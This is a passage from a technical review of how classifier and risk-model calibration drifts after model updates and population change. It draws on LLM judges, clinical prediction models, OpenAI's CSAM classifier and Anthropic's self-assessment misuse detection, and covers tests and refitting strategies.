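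All of this concerns thresholds. A service that turns probe scores into probabilities would need more than harmless prompts, because the correct Platt map also depends on how the update changed the scores of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent paper on probes that predict the errors of vision-language models. It found that post-training mostly shifted the scores, which preserved their ranking but left the probabilities miscalibrated. It also showed that no map based only on unlabelled scores can be right for every update. Two updates can produce the same overall set of scores, with the high scores belonging mostly to harmful messages after one update and mostly to harmless messages after the other, and telling these cases apart requires labels.

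### Judges that change between versions

Language models also serve as judges that score essays, code or other models' answers. A pipeline may accept everything that scores at least 6, or keep the top 30%, and its operators may replace the judge whenever a new version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how replacing the judge affects the scores.

Successive versions of three open models (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2) scored the same 348 machine-learning research proposals. Of these, 48 were anchors, a fixed reference set that included 12 clean and 12 flawed proposals. The prompt stayed the same, so any systematic difference in the scores came from the new model.

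A language model can give the same text different scores on two occasions, so after comparing the versions, Zhang and Yang ran each one a second time to separate this noise from the effect of the update. For Qwen, 24% of the top 30% changed between two runs of the old version, and 29% changed between two runs of the new one. Switching from the old version to the new one added 12 percentage points to the average of these rates, compared with 35 points for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

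(Zhang and Yang's headline figures for the total change in the selection are 37%, 39% and 59%. They don't match the repeat analysis, which implies about 38%, 52% and 34%. Tied scores may explain part of the discrepancy, since many proposals had the same score and the choice among them is arbitrary. The added changes are the better guide to the effect of an update, but their exact size is uncertain.)

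Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a judge can change. In one, its origin moves, so all scores go up or down and the order stays the same. Qwen's update was mostly a shift of this kind, making scores about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. In another, the order changes, so some proposals overtake others. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43, so the average changed little because these two large shifts partly cancelled out.

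The third kind is a loss of resolution, which happened to Mistral. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished clean proposals from flawed ones, but the defects no longer affected the score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation. The problem didn't occur when the same model reviewed code. Guard models can fail in a similar way. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gave scores that were almost all 0 or 1.

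The direction of the shift was unpredictable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 standard deviations more strictly than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger model scored them 0.42 more leniently than its smaller one. An intercept fitted to correct the shift from one update may therefore worsen calibration after the next.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether the gap between versions arose because the newer judges had more knowledge of the research. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Irrelevant facts in the same format moved the scores at least as much as relevant ones, another sign that changing the prompt can make a threshold unreliable even if the model stays the same.

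### The compatibility test

To catch these problems before deployment, Zhang and Yang propose scoring the anchors with both versions, which takes about 200 calls to the models, and asking three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half of its scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not deploy it |
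| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less on the ranking than each does with its own repeat run | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The evidence is most convincing for the first question. Mistral's identical scores were obvious, but the gap between clean and flawed anchors was so close to the limit that the check would have flagged it in only about half of random resamples. For judges that worked properly, about 24 anchors were enough, provided the set included both clean and flawed examples.

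The second question may be too sensitive. All three open models agreed less across versions than with their own repeat runs, so applied literally, the test would require rescoring after Qwen's update, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a change of origin. GPT's two versions would also fail it on the anchors. Setting a minimum size for the difference would make the question more useful. Zhang and Yang also chose the limits after seeing part of the data, then froze them and applied them to the GPT and DeepSeek updates. Both times, the result was to recalibrate. For GPT, scoring another 220 proposals confirmed that the judge had shifted. The two versions disagreed on 32.7% of accept-or-reject decisions, compared with 12.5% on the anchors.

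Recalibration helped in some cases. For GPT, an isotonic map from old scores to new ones, fitted on the anchors, reduced the disagreement on decisions from 32.7% to 19.1%. It did not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because the map preserves their order. For Qwen, the best map only reduced the average error in predicting the new score from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, every map was worse than leaving the scores unchanged. No map can predict every new score exactly if proposals with the same old score have different new scores, because it gives them all the same prediction.

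Unlike Platt scaling, these maps predict the new judge's scores from the old judge's, which is useful when a pipeline has thousands of old scores and its operators want to avoid the expense of new ones. They don't test whether either judge is right. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open judges, so forcing them to resemble Gemma 3's would lose a real improvement. The change in order matters less for the chat service, which scores each new message once. It can fit a new map from the new model's scores to labelled outcomes, and that map can be well calibrated even if many messages have changed rank.

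## Calibration records from deployed systems

The experiments in the previous section changed the model and kept the data the same. In most hospital records, the risk model stays fixed for years while patients and treatments change. These are the longest records of calibration in deployed systems, partly because a hospital usually learns what happened to a patient whether or not the model predicted it.

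### Heart surgery and kidney injury

EuroSCORE, first published in 1999, estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) write in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that its logistic version soon became outdated because outcomes improved so fast. Hickey and colleagues (2013) measured the drift in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, using about ten years of operations in England and Wales. Deaths in hospital fell from about 4% to under 3%, while the average predicted risk rose from under 6% to over 7%, partly because patients were getting older. By the end, the model predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. It still ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC of around 0.8 throughout.

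If the whole error was in the intercept, a predicted risk of 20% at the end of that period meant a true risk of about 8%. A surgeon who turned away patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more would have refused many whose true risk was less than half the predicted risk.

EuroSCORE II came out in 2012, about 13 years after the original. Jenkins and colleagues point out that doctors may make many wrong decisions before anyone rechecks a model, and that a new model can be out of date on the day of its release. If the death rate falls steadily from 5% to 3% over the five years of data collection, a model that ignores time will predict about 4% on average, a third higher than the final rate.

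For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models on 2003 data on admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but came to overestimate risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the growing error mainly to changes in how common kidney injury was.

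A change in how a predictor is measured can also cause miscalibration. Jenkins and colleagues cite nine real examples, collected by Luijken and others. A hospital that buys a different blood analyser can therefore miscalibrate a risk model without changing the model itself.

### COVID-19 survival on a sliding window

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, studied a much faster drift. Their calculator estimates the chance that a patient admitted with COVID-19 will be alive after 28 days. They used records from March 2020 to May 2022 for 34,912 patients at 12 hospitals of Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. They fitted the calculator on early patients from 11 hospitals, tested it on 1,889 from the twelfth, and then applied it to 25,677 later patients from all 12.

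Survival was 77.0% among the early patients and 89.1% among the later ones. The calculator's AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758, but its calibration error, the average absolute gap between the predictions and a smoothed curve of the observed frequencies, rose from 0.047 to 0.119. The later error of 11.9 percentage points is close to the 12.1-point rise in survival, so most of it was probably a general underestimate of survival.

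A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.912 to 0.945 while calibration got worse, so a team watching only that measure would have thought the model was improving. The area also measures ranking, but even random scores have an area equal to the share of positive outcomes. The positive outcome here is survival, and its share had risen by about 11 points since the first test.

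Levy and colleagues then tested automatic repairs. They measured the error on the latest 2,000 patients, moved this window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever the error exceeded 0.03. They also did this for an ordinary logistic regression and for boosted trees. The calibration errors over the whole later period were:

| Model | No updates | Intercept refitted | Intercept and slope refitted |
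|---|---|---|---|
| Survival calculator | 0.119 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Boosted trees | 0.109 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Adjusting the intercept produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration. Retraining the boosted trees on recent patients calibrated them no better, at 0.015, and lowered their AUROC to 0.749, compared with 0.759 when only the intercept changed. This is a good reason to try adjusting the intercept first, at least when the main change is in how common the outcome is.

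The window detects changes with some delay. If a well-calibrated model suddenly became wrong by 12 points, the first 500 patients after the change would make up a quarter of the window and raise the average error to about 3 points, right at the limit. Their outcomes would also take 28 days to arrive. Noise alone could exceed a much lower limit, though. With an 11% death rate and ten bins of 200 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of up to 1.8 points by chance.

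The frozen and updated calculators can be compared fairly because both were tested on the same patients. The comparison between the early and late periods is weaker because the early test used one hospital and the later one used all 12, so some of the increase from 0.047 to 0.119 could be due to the change in hospitals. The records also don't show why survival rose from 83.8% in the alpha period to 90.3% in delta and 91.5% in omicron, because vaccination and treatment changed over the same months. Refitting the intercept corrects the average without identifying the cause, so it can't be used to predict when the next correction will be due.

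### Two hospitals, two intercepts

In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model that estimates the risk of medium-to-giant aneurysms (bulges in the heart's arteries) in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. They had to correct for a difference in aneurysm rates between two hospitals, which were 2.4% in Suzhou (55 of 2,334 children) and 9.7% in Fuzhou (43 of 443).

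The model overestimated the risk at both hospitals. It predicted about 18 times as many cases as occurred in the Suzhou test group (a ratio of actual to predicted cases of 0.054) and nearly five times as many in Fuzhou (0.21). The main cause was that the developers had raised the share of children with aneurysms in the training data from 2.4% to 49% to give the model more positive cases to learn from.

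Refitting the intercept separately for each hospital brought both ratios to 1.00 and left the AUROC at 0.732 in Suzhou and 0.689 in Fuzhou. The correct intercepts differ considerably. The prevalence correction alone changes a raw probability of 0.50 to about 0.025 in Suzhou and 0.10 in Fuzhou. The model is available as an online calculator, but a doctor at a third hospital would need to know the local prevalence before trusting its percentages.

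The ratios of 1.00 are weak evidence of calibration because Zhang and colleagues fitted each intercept on the same children they used to check it, which forced the totals to match. The more informative Brier scores fell from 0.201 to 0.022 in Suzhou and from 0.241 to 0.089 in Fuzhou, but giving every child the hospital's average risk would have scored 0.022 and 0.088. The refit removed a very large overestimate, but by this measure the new predictions were only about as accurate as the base rate.

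The model also still overestimated risk among Fuzhou children with predictions above 0.20. Adjusting the intercept can't fix this if the rest of the curve is right. Because this was a retrospective study of two hospitals, it contains no record of how calibration changed after the calculator went online.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

If doctors act on a deployed risk model's prediction and the treatment works, the predicted event may not happen, and the model then looks wrong even though its prediction helped the patient. A model tested on old records does not have this problem.

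Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of dying without treatment, and a model correctly gives them 0.20. The hospital treats everyone above 0.15, which halves their risk, so 100 patients die instead of 200. In a calibration check, the observed frequency is 10%, and the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then refits the model, similar patients get 0.10, fall below the threshold and go untreated. Of the next 1,000 patients, 200 die, and the model appears to underestimate risk at the next check.

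Lenert and others, cited by Jenkins and colleagues, argue that models without surveillance can become hazardous because they alter the data later used to judge them. In this example, surveillance that compares only predictions with outcomes would still be misleading. The hospital also has to record who received treatment and decide whether the probability should mean the risk with treatment or without it.

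The EuroSCORE record clearly shows that predicted and observed deaths moved apart, but it can't establish whether this happened because surgery improved or because surgeons used the score to prepare more carefully for risky operations. To separate these causes, a hospital would need a controlled comparison, such as hiding the score from some randomly chosen surgeons. The kidney models of Davis and colleagues avoid this problem because they were research models run on past admissions, so their predictions could not have affected treatment.

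In content moderation, blocking a threatening message doesn't change its correct label, but it can change what users send next. In the earlier reliability diagram of 1,000 messages, 24 of the 800 that scored below 0.05 were harmful. If users reword blocked messages and get 40 more past the filter, 64 of 840 low-scoring messages are harmful, and the risk in that group rises from 3% to 7.6%. Penalties can have the opposite effect. ChatGPT now pauses a user's access for 24 hours after certain attempts to find child abuse material. This might make such attempts rarer, and scores calibrated before the change would then be too high.

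### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which it offers free to approved organisations. Services already detect known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but the classifier is for images that nobody has identified before. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes it as giving each image a score to guide human reviewers. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), to get access an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

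The chat service in our running example automatically blocks its highest-scoring messages and sends the middling ones to people. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that people review "high-confidence or high-severity signals" too, which makes sense when a false positive could lead to a report to the authorities. The guide also lists a Google tool that assigns images a higher review priority when abuse is more likely. These priorities can order a queue correctly without being calibrated probabilities.

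OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that the new classifier would catch about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags, and that an image it flagged was about twice as likely to be abusive as one flagged by the existing tool. These estimates are consistent with each other. For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same number of abusive images, and the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%.

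This is a big improvement for reviewers, who would look at about half as many innocent pictures to find the same amount of abuse. It is evidence that the classifier discriminates better at the thresholds OpenAI compared. But the comparison doesn't show what share of all abusive images the classifier catches. The result would be the same if there were 120 abusive images and it caught 83% of them, or 1,000 and it caught 10%. The comparison also doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare the flagged images' scores with the share that turned out to be abusive.

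The results from early partners have the same limitation. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. Plotting this observed frequency on a reliability diagram would also require the average score of those flags. If the average were 0.75, the classifier would be close to calibrated in that range, but if it were 0.98, the classifier would be badly overconfident. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That figure depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier, so it can't be compared with fal's.

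The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier has sections on demographic performance, precision in the online evaluation and known limitations, but none of its headings mentions calibration. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praise the card's detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, and note that other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards.

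The card's most worrying result is a racial gap in detection. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive test images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test set is representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

These are detection rates at one threshold, so they don't establish whether the scores are miscalibrated for Black children. If the scores of abusive images were normally distributed in every group, a downward shift of 0.7 to 1 standard deviations for Black children would produce the gap. If innocent images of Black children also scored lower by the same amount, a separate intercept for that group would correct the gap. If they didn't, the classifier is worse at telling abusive images from innocent ones in that group, and no calibration map can fix that. Readers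 could tell which is the case only if OpenAI published the share of abusive images at each score for each group, or at least the false-positive rates.

Logged scores can also mislead because a 0 sometimes means that the model didn't check the content for a category. OpenAI's general moderation model, a separate product, can check some categories only in text, including sexual content involving minors. If a developer sends an image alone, the model returns a score of 0 for those categories. A team using its logs to check calibration would have to remove these zeros.

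### Anthropic's self-assessment

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has its chatbot Claude judge its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking about the safety of the conversation. Claude answers with a compact assessment that covers:

- whether the user may be asking for something harmful, and what kind of harm it is
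- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence of explanation

This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse with it that other methods had missed.

Reviewers use the priority score to decide where to start. As with Google's tool, the score only has to put the cases in a sensible order. A probable but minor violation and an unlikely but catastrophic one might deserve the same priority, so a team shouldn't put such a score into the cost formula as if it were a probability.

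Anthropic compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a language model with its own instructions for spotting misuse. With false positives limited to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This is an easy way to test on large amounts of traffic, and it's reassuring that agreement is highest for high-priority conversations. But it measures agreement between two models, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower than 78%.

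Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them and no harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 700, or 546. It might flag anywhere from none to all of the 300 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. Any of those 300 it flagged would count as false positives in this test. Self-assessment found some misuse that nothing else did, which suggests that such cases exist.

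Self-assessment also ties the classifier to the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, because the assessments improve as Claude does. But every new version of Claude is also a new classifier, so its scores may shift in the ways described in the previous section.

### Labels only for flagged cases

Moderation teams usually don't find out about the harmful messages their classifiers missed, whereas hospitals do find out about the deaths their models didn't predict. Before the new image classifier came out, OpenAI said its expert review of possible child abuse "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". Anthropic likewise uses priority scores to direct reviewers to cases that already look suspicious.

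There are good reasons to work this way. Review is expensive, people's conversations are private, and looking at abuse images harms reviewers. Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in most countries, so an ordinary company can't keep its own test set. OpenAI could measure detection rates by group because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave it controlled access to data from past cases. Those data cover only cases that someone had already found, so they would not include a kind of abuse that no one has yet detected.

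A team can still use records of flagged cases to detect changes within days, such as when reviewers used to confirm 80% of the flags with scores around 0.8 and now confirm 60%. The records are much less useful for refitting a calibration map, because the map also applies to the messages nobody reviewed.

The thousand messages from the reliability diagram show what can go wrong. Suppose reviewers label every message that scores above 0.05 and none below. Among the 200 they see, the classifier predicted 90 harmful messages and there were 65, so the team reasonably concludes that the scores are too high and refits the intercept. The new intercept lowers every logit by about 0.78:

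| | Scores above 0.05 | Scores below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 800 |
| Harmful, by the original scores | 90 | 16 |
| Harmful, after the refit | 65 | 7 |
| Actually harmful | 65 | 24 |

After the refit, the scores match the actual harm rate on average for the reviewed messages, which have labels, but become less accurate for the unreviewed ones. The original scores already underestimated the risk there, and the new scores predict less than a third of the actual harm. From its own records, the team would also believe that it catches every harmful message, when it catches only 65 of 89 (73%).

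The error can then compound. After the refit, messages that used to score between 0.05 and 0.10 fall below the review threshold, so reviewers stop labelling them too. The next refit will use an even narrower set of cases unless the service also labels some messages it didn't flag.

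## Checking and refitting calibration after an update

A review queue contains only flagged messages, so a team that relies on it can't tell whether a new model misses more harm than the old one. A proper check needs scores from both versions for the same messages, and labels for some messages that neither version flagged. For the chat service, it could go like this:

1. Before the update, store the model version together with its calibration map and thresholds.
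2. Run the same stored messages through both versions.
3. Compare the flag rates, the harm rates near each threshold and the ranking.
4. Let the new version score fresh traffic, label a random sample that includes unflagged messages, and weight each label by the number of messages it represents.
5. Decide whether to keep the map, refit it, move the thresholds or reject the update.
6. Store the new version with its own map and thresholds, and monitor it.

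### Scoring the same messages twice

The stored record should cover everything that can move a score, including the prompt and the number format of a compressed model.

Small changes are much easier to detect when both versions score the same messages. Suppose the old version flags 500 of 10,000 stored messages and the new one flags 560, with 100 flagged only by the new version and 40 only by the old. The increase of 60 has a 95% interval of about 37 to 83, because only the 140 messages on which the versions disagree add noise. If each version had scored a different 10,000 messages, the interval would have been about −2 to 122. A person should read the 140 messages first.

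To compare harm rates near a threshold, the team should apply the old map to the new scores and pick the messages that now land near 0.05, because messages that the old version scored near 0.05 may now score 0.01 or 0.20. To compare ranking, it can use the AUROC and the share of harmful messages that each version catches at a 1% false-positive rate, since the AUROC may barely move when the ranking changes only among the highest scores.

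The new version may have trained on some of the stored messages, which would make it look better than it is. The stored set also reflects old traffic. It works well for comparing versions, but the labels for a new calibration map should come from fresh traffic. The new version can score this traffic in the background while the old one still makes the decisions.

### How many labels to collect

To measure a rate p to within d either way at 95% confidence, a team needs about

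n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

labelled cases. The tolerance d can come from the costs. If 6% of messages at the review threshold are harmful instead of 5%, allowing one costs 1.2 on average when a review would cost 1, a loss of 0.2. At the blocking threshold, it takes an error of two points to lose 0.2 per message.

| Rate to measure | Tolerance | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% harmful, near the review threshold | 1 point | 1,825 |
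| 90% harmful, near the blocking threshold | 2 points | 865 |
| 1% false positives | 0.6 points | about 1,000 harmless |
| 1% false positives | 0.25 points | about 6,100 harmless |
| 0.1% false positives | 0.025 points | about 61,000 harmless |

A set of 1,000 harmless messages is enough to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, but not from 1% to 1.3%.

The first two rows apply to messages with scores close to the threshold. To estimate the total amount of harm, the service also has to sample the rest of its traffic, and it can label a larger share of the higher scores:

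| New score | Messages received | Labelled | Messages per label | Harmful labels | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 0.05 to 0.60 | 15,000 | 600 | 25 | 120 | 3,000 |
| above 0.60 | 5,000 | 400 | 12.5 | 280 | 3,500 |

The weighted total is 8,900 harmful messages, or 8.9%, with a 95% interval of about 8.1% to 9.7%. Without the weights, the rate would look like 15.3%.

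A small sample of unflagged messages may contain no harmful messages even when the classifier is missing many. If none of 1,000 sampled messages are harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 missed messages in every million unflagged ones.

### Tests that give a yes or no

A team may want a rule that passes or fails the old map instead of a diagram to interpret. The usual choice in medicine is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares observed and predicted counts in each bin:

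H = Σₖ (observedₖ − expectedₖ)² / (nₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ))

where p̄ₖ is the mean prediction in bin k. According to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), H approximately follows a chi-square distribution with G − 2 degrees of freedom for G bins if the model is right. That applies to the data used for fitting. For a fixed map on fresh data, the usual number is G.

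The three bins of the earlier reliability diagram contribute 4.1, 7.1 and 22.2 to the test statistic. The total of 33.4 is far above the 5% critical value of 7.8, so the calibration map fails the test. But most of the total comes from the 50 highest-scoring messages, and the bin with all the missed harm contributes the least.

With enough data, this test rejects almost any map. If messages scored 0.050 are harmful 5.1% of the time, a million labels would expose the difference, although it hardly matters to the service. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes two changes for safety-critical forecasts, which are to tolerate small errors and to reject only overconfidence. Valentin developed them for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or a robot's position, but both ideas carry over. At the review threshold, the chat service might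 accept a harm rate of up to 6% and not mind a rate below 5%. (At the blocking threshold, the risky error is the opposite one, because too high a score blocks harmless messages.)

It also matters whether the check must show that the calibration map is acceptable or that it is unacceptable. With 1,825 labels, about 127 or more harmful messages would show that the rate is above 6%, 92 or fewer would show that it is below, and anything in between is inconclusive. If the true rate is exactly 5%, a sample of this size will show that the map is acceptable only slightly more than half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,300 labels. For a safety filter, it seems right to require evidence that the new version is acceptable and to pay for the extra labels.

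Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *T-Cal* that a test can detect miscalibration only if the true frequency varies smoothly enough with the score. If the harm rate jumped between 3% and 7% with every tiny change in the score, the jumps would average out in any finite sample.

Running several tests at once also makes false alarms more likely. A service with 14 harm categories and two thresholds for each makes 28 checks. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks.

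### Checking again and again

Monitoring makes this problem worse because the checks never end. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a common method that retests a moving window after every observation raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

Sequential tests allow for this. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. For example, the service could start with 1 and, for each labelled message that scores about 0.05, multiply by 2 if the message is harmful and by 0.947 if it isn't. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a 10% harm rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate. If the true rate is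 5%, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks it.

If the rate has risen to 10%, the product reaches 20 after roughly 145 labelled messages. At 7% it tends to shrink, so this test would probably miss the change. A product designed for 7% would take about 800 messages to reach 20. The service can run both products and average them, since the average of e-values is also an e-value. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) describes a replacement for the binned test above that uses e-values.

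*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a monitor that checks whether calibration has changed, not whether it is good. On simulated forecasts of a continuous quantity, the monitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of runs. It needed 77 observations on average to detect a sudden general change, but 1,919 when the change at first affected only some inputs. An older detector called ADWIN was faster and raised fewer false alarms in this test, but it offers no guarantee for an endless stream. Farran's monitor becomes slower to detect changes after a long stable period, which is a good reason to restart it at each model update.

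An alarm is more useful if it shows what to fix. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates intercept errors from slope errors in models that predict early mortgage repayment. The method takes the number of loans repaid each month as given and checks only the predictions of which loans they would be. To apply this to messages, suppose exactly one of two messages is harmful, and their logits are 0 and −2. With a calibration slope of 1, the higher-scoring message has an 88% chance of being the harmful one. With a slope of 0.5, the chance is 73%. The intercept cancels out, so a general rise in harm can't be mistaken for a change in slope.

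Xu applied this to 1.3 million US mortgages. In the test period, which began in 2016, the intercept monitor raised its first alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The test for an unacceptably low slope never raised an alarm, so the obvious repair was a new intercept, although a more sensitive rule did detect a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018. Xu also found that month-to-month swings in AUROC are mostly unhelpful. For the retrained model, simulations with a fixed slope reproduced about 70% of the variance in AUROC, so one month of low AUROC is not a good reason to retrain.

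### Keep, refit or retrain

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Differences are within the noise or too small to matter | Keep the map |
| The odds of harm are wrong by a similar factor at all scores | Refit the intercept |
| Scores are too extreme or too moderate | Refit the slope and intercept |
| Only the false-positive rate matters, and harmless scores have moved | Reset the threshold |
| Ranking is worse, or many scores have merged into one | Retrain, or keep the old version |

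The choice also depends on how many harmful messages the team has. Refitting can correct the old map's error, but it adds noise. If only the intercept is wrong, refitting it helps on average when the old error is larger than the standard error of the new estimate. With 20 harmful messages among 1,000, the standard error was 0.23 in the earlier calculation, so refitting helps on average if the old map's odds are wrong by a factor of more than about 1.25. With 200 among 10,000, the threshold is a factor of 1.07.

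Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, measured this trade-off on a model of death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, using about 456 patients and 60 deaths each time, and tested each update on the next quarter's patients:

| Strategy | Parameters refitted | Brier score | Calibration slope |
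|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.77 |
| Let a series of tests decide | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.12 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.02 |

Sixty deaths are far too few to fit 15 parameters, and the full refit was no better than doing nothing. With eight quarters of data per update, it caught up and also scored 0.113. None of the strategies did very well, however, since predicting the average death rate for everyone would have scored about 0.115.

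The tests in the fourth row follow the closed testing procedure. It first compares the original model with a complete refit and keeps the original if the refit doesn't fit significantly better. Otherwise it tries a new intercept, then a new intercept and slope, and stops at the first one that fits about as well as the complete refit. Five of the 12 updates it made here were complete refits on a single quarter's data. With so few deaths, always refitting the intercept was safer.

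Refitting on a fixed schedule can also do harm. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating made calibration slightly worse when the event rate was constant. When the rate rose or fell, the model without updates became less well calibrated at each step. This supports checking often but refitting only when there is evidence of a calibration error.

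### Recalibration and retraining on loans

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared four schedules for updating a model of loan defaults, using data on 1.35 million loans. They trained the first model on loans issued before 2010 and tested each schedule on every year from 2010 to 2018. They counted a recalibration as one unit of cost and a retraining as five.

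| Policy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy was based on how much the applicants had changed and whether AUROC or ECE had crossed an alarm level. Over the nine years, it led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The retraining produced about three-fifths of the AUROC gain from retraining every year.

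Volatility is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in ECE. Rahman and Tabassum favour the triggered policy because its volatility is lowest, but volatility is a strange thing to minimise, because it rises when a model improves and isn't affected by a large calibration error that stays constant. Dropping one of the two recalibrations would have taken less work and lowered the ECE to 0.026, but it would have counted as worse because volatility rose to 0.035. The intervals for volatility also overlap, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the triggers using the same nine years they tested on.

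Annual recalibration had the highest volatility. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that isotonic regression, which they used for every recalibration, fitted the noise in each year's data too closely. That is plausible for the early years, but with about 150,000 loans a year on average, the one-year delay from fitting each map to the previous year's loans may matter more. A real lender might have to wait even longer to find out which loans defaulted. The study didn't test Platt scaling, so it doesn't show whether a map with only two parameters would have been steadier.

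### Online Platt scaling

A service can adjust the slope and intercept after every labelled message instead of waiting for a scheduled refit. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) do this in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* using online logistic regression, which takes a small step to reduce the log loss each time a new label arrives.

They prove a limit on the regret, the total log loss minus that of the best fixed slope and intercept in hindsight. After N messages, the regret is at most

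2(e^B + 10B) ln N + 1

provided that all raw scores are between 0.01 and 0.99 and the best slope and intercept satisfy slope² + intercept² ≤ B², with B at least 1. For B = 2, this allows an average excess loss of 0.05 per message after 10,000 messages and 0.0008 after a million. The limit holds for any sequence of messages and labels. But when 2% of messages are harmful, giving every message a probability of 0.02 has a log loss of only 0.10, so an excess of 0.05 isn't much of a guarantee. The best fixed map may also be badly calibrated itself.

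Gupta and Ramdas sorted four real datasets by features such as age to create gradual drift. On these datasets, online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than a map fitted once. They also tried refitting an ordinary Platt map at regular intervals, every 500 cases in the three larger datasets. This worked almost as well there but did much worse in some simulations with strong drift.

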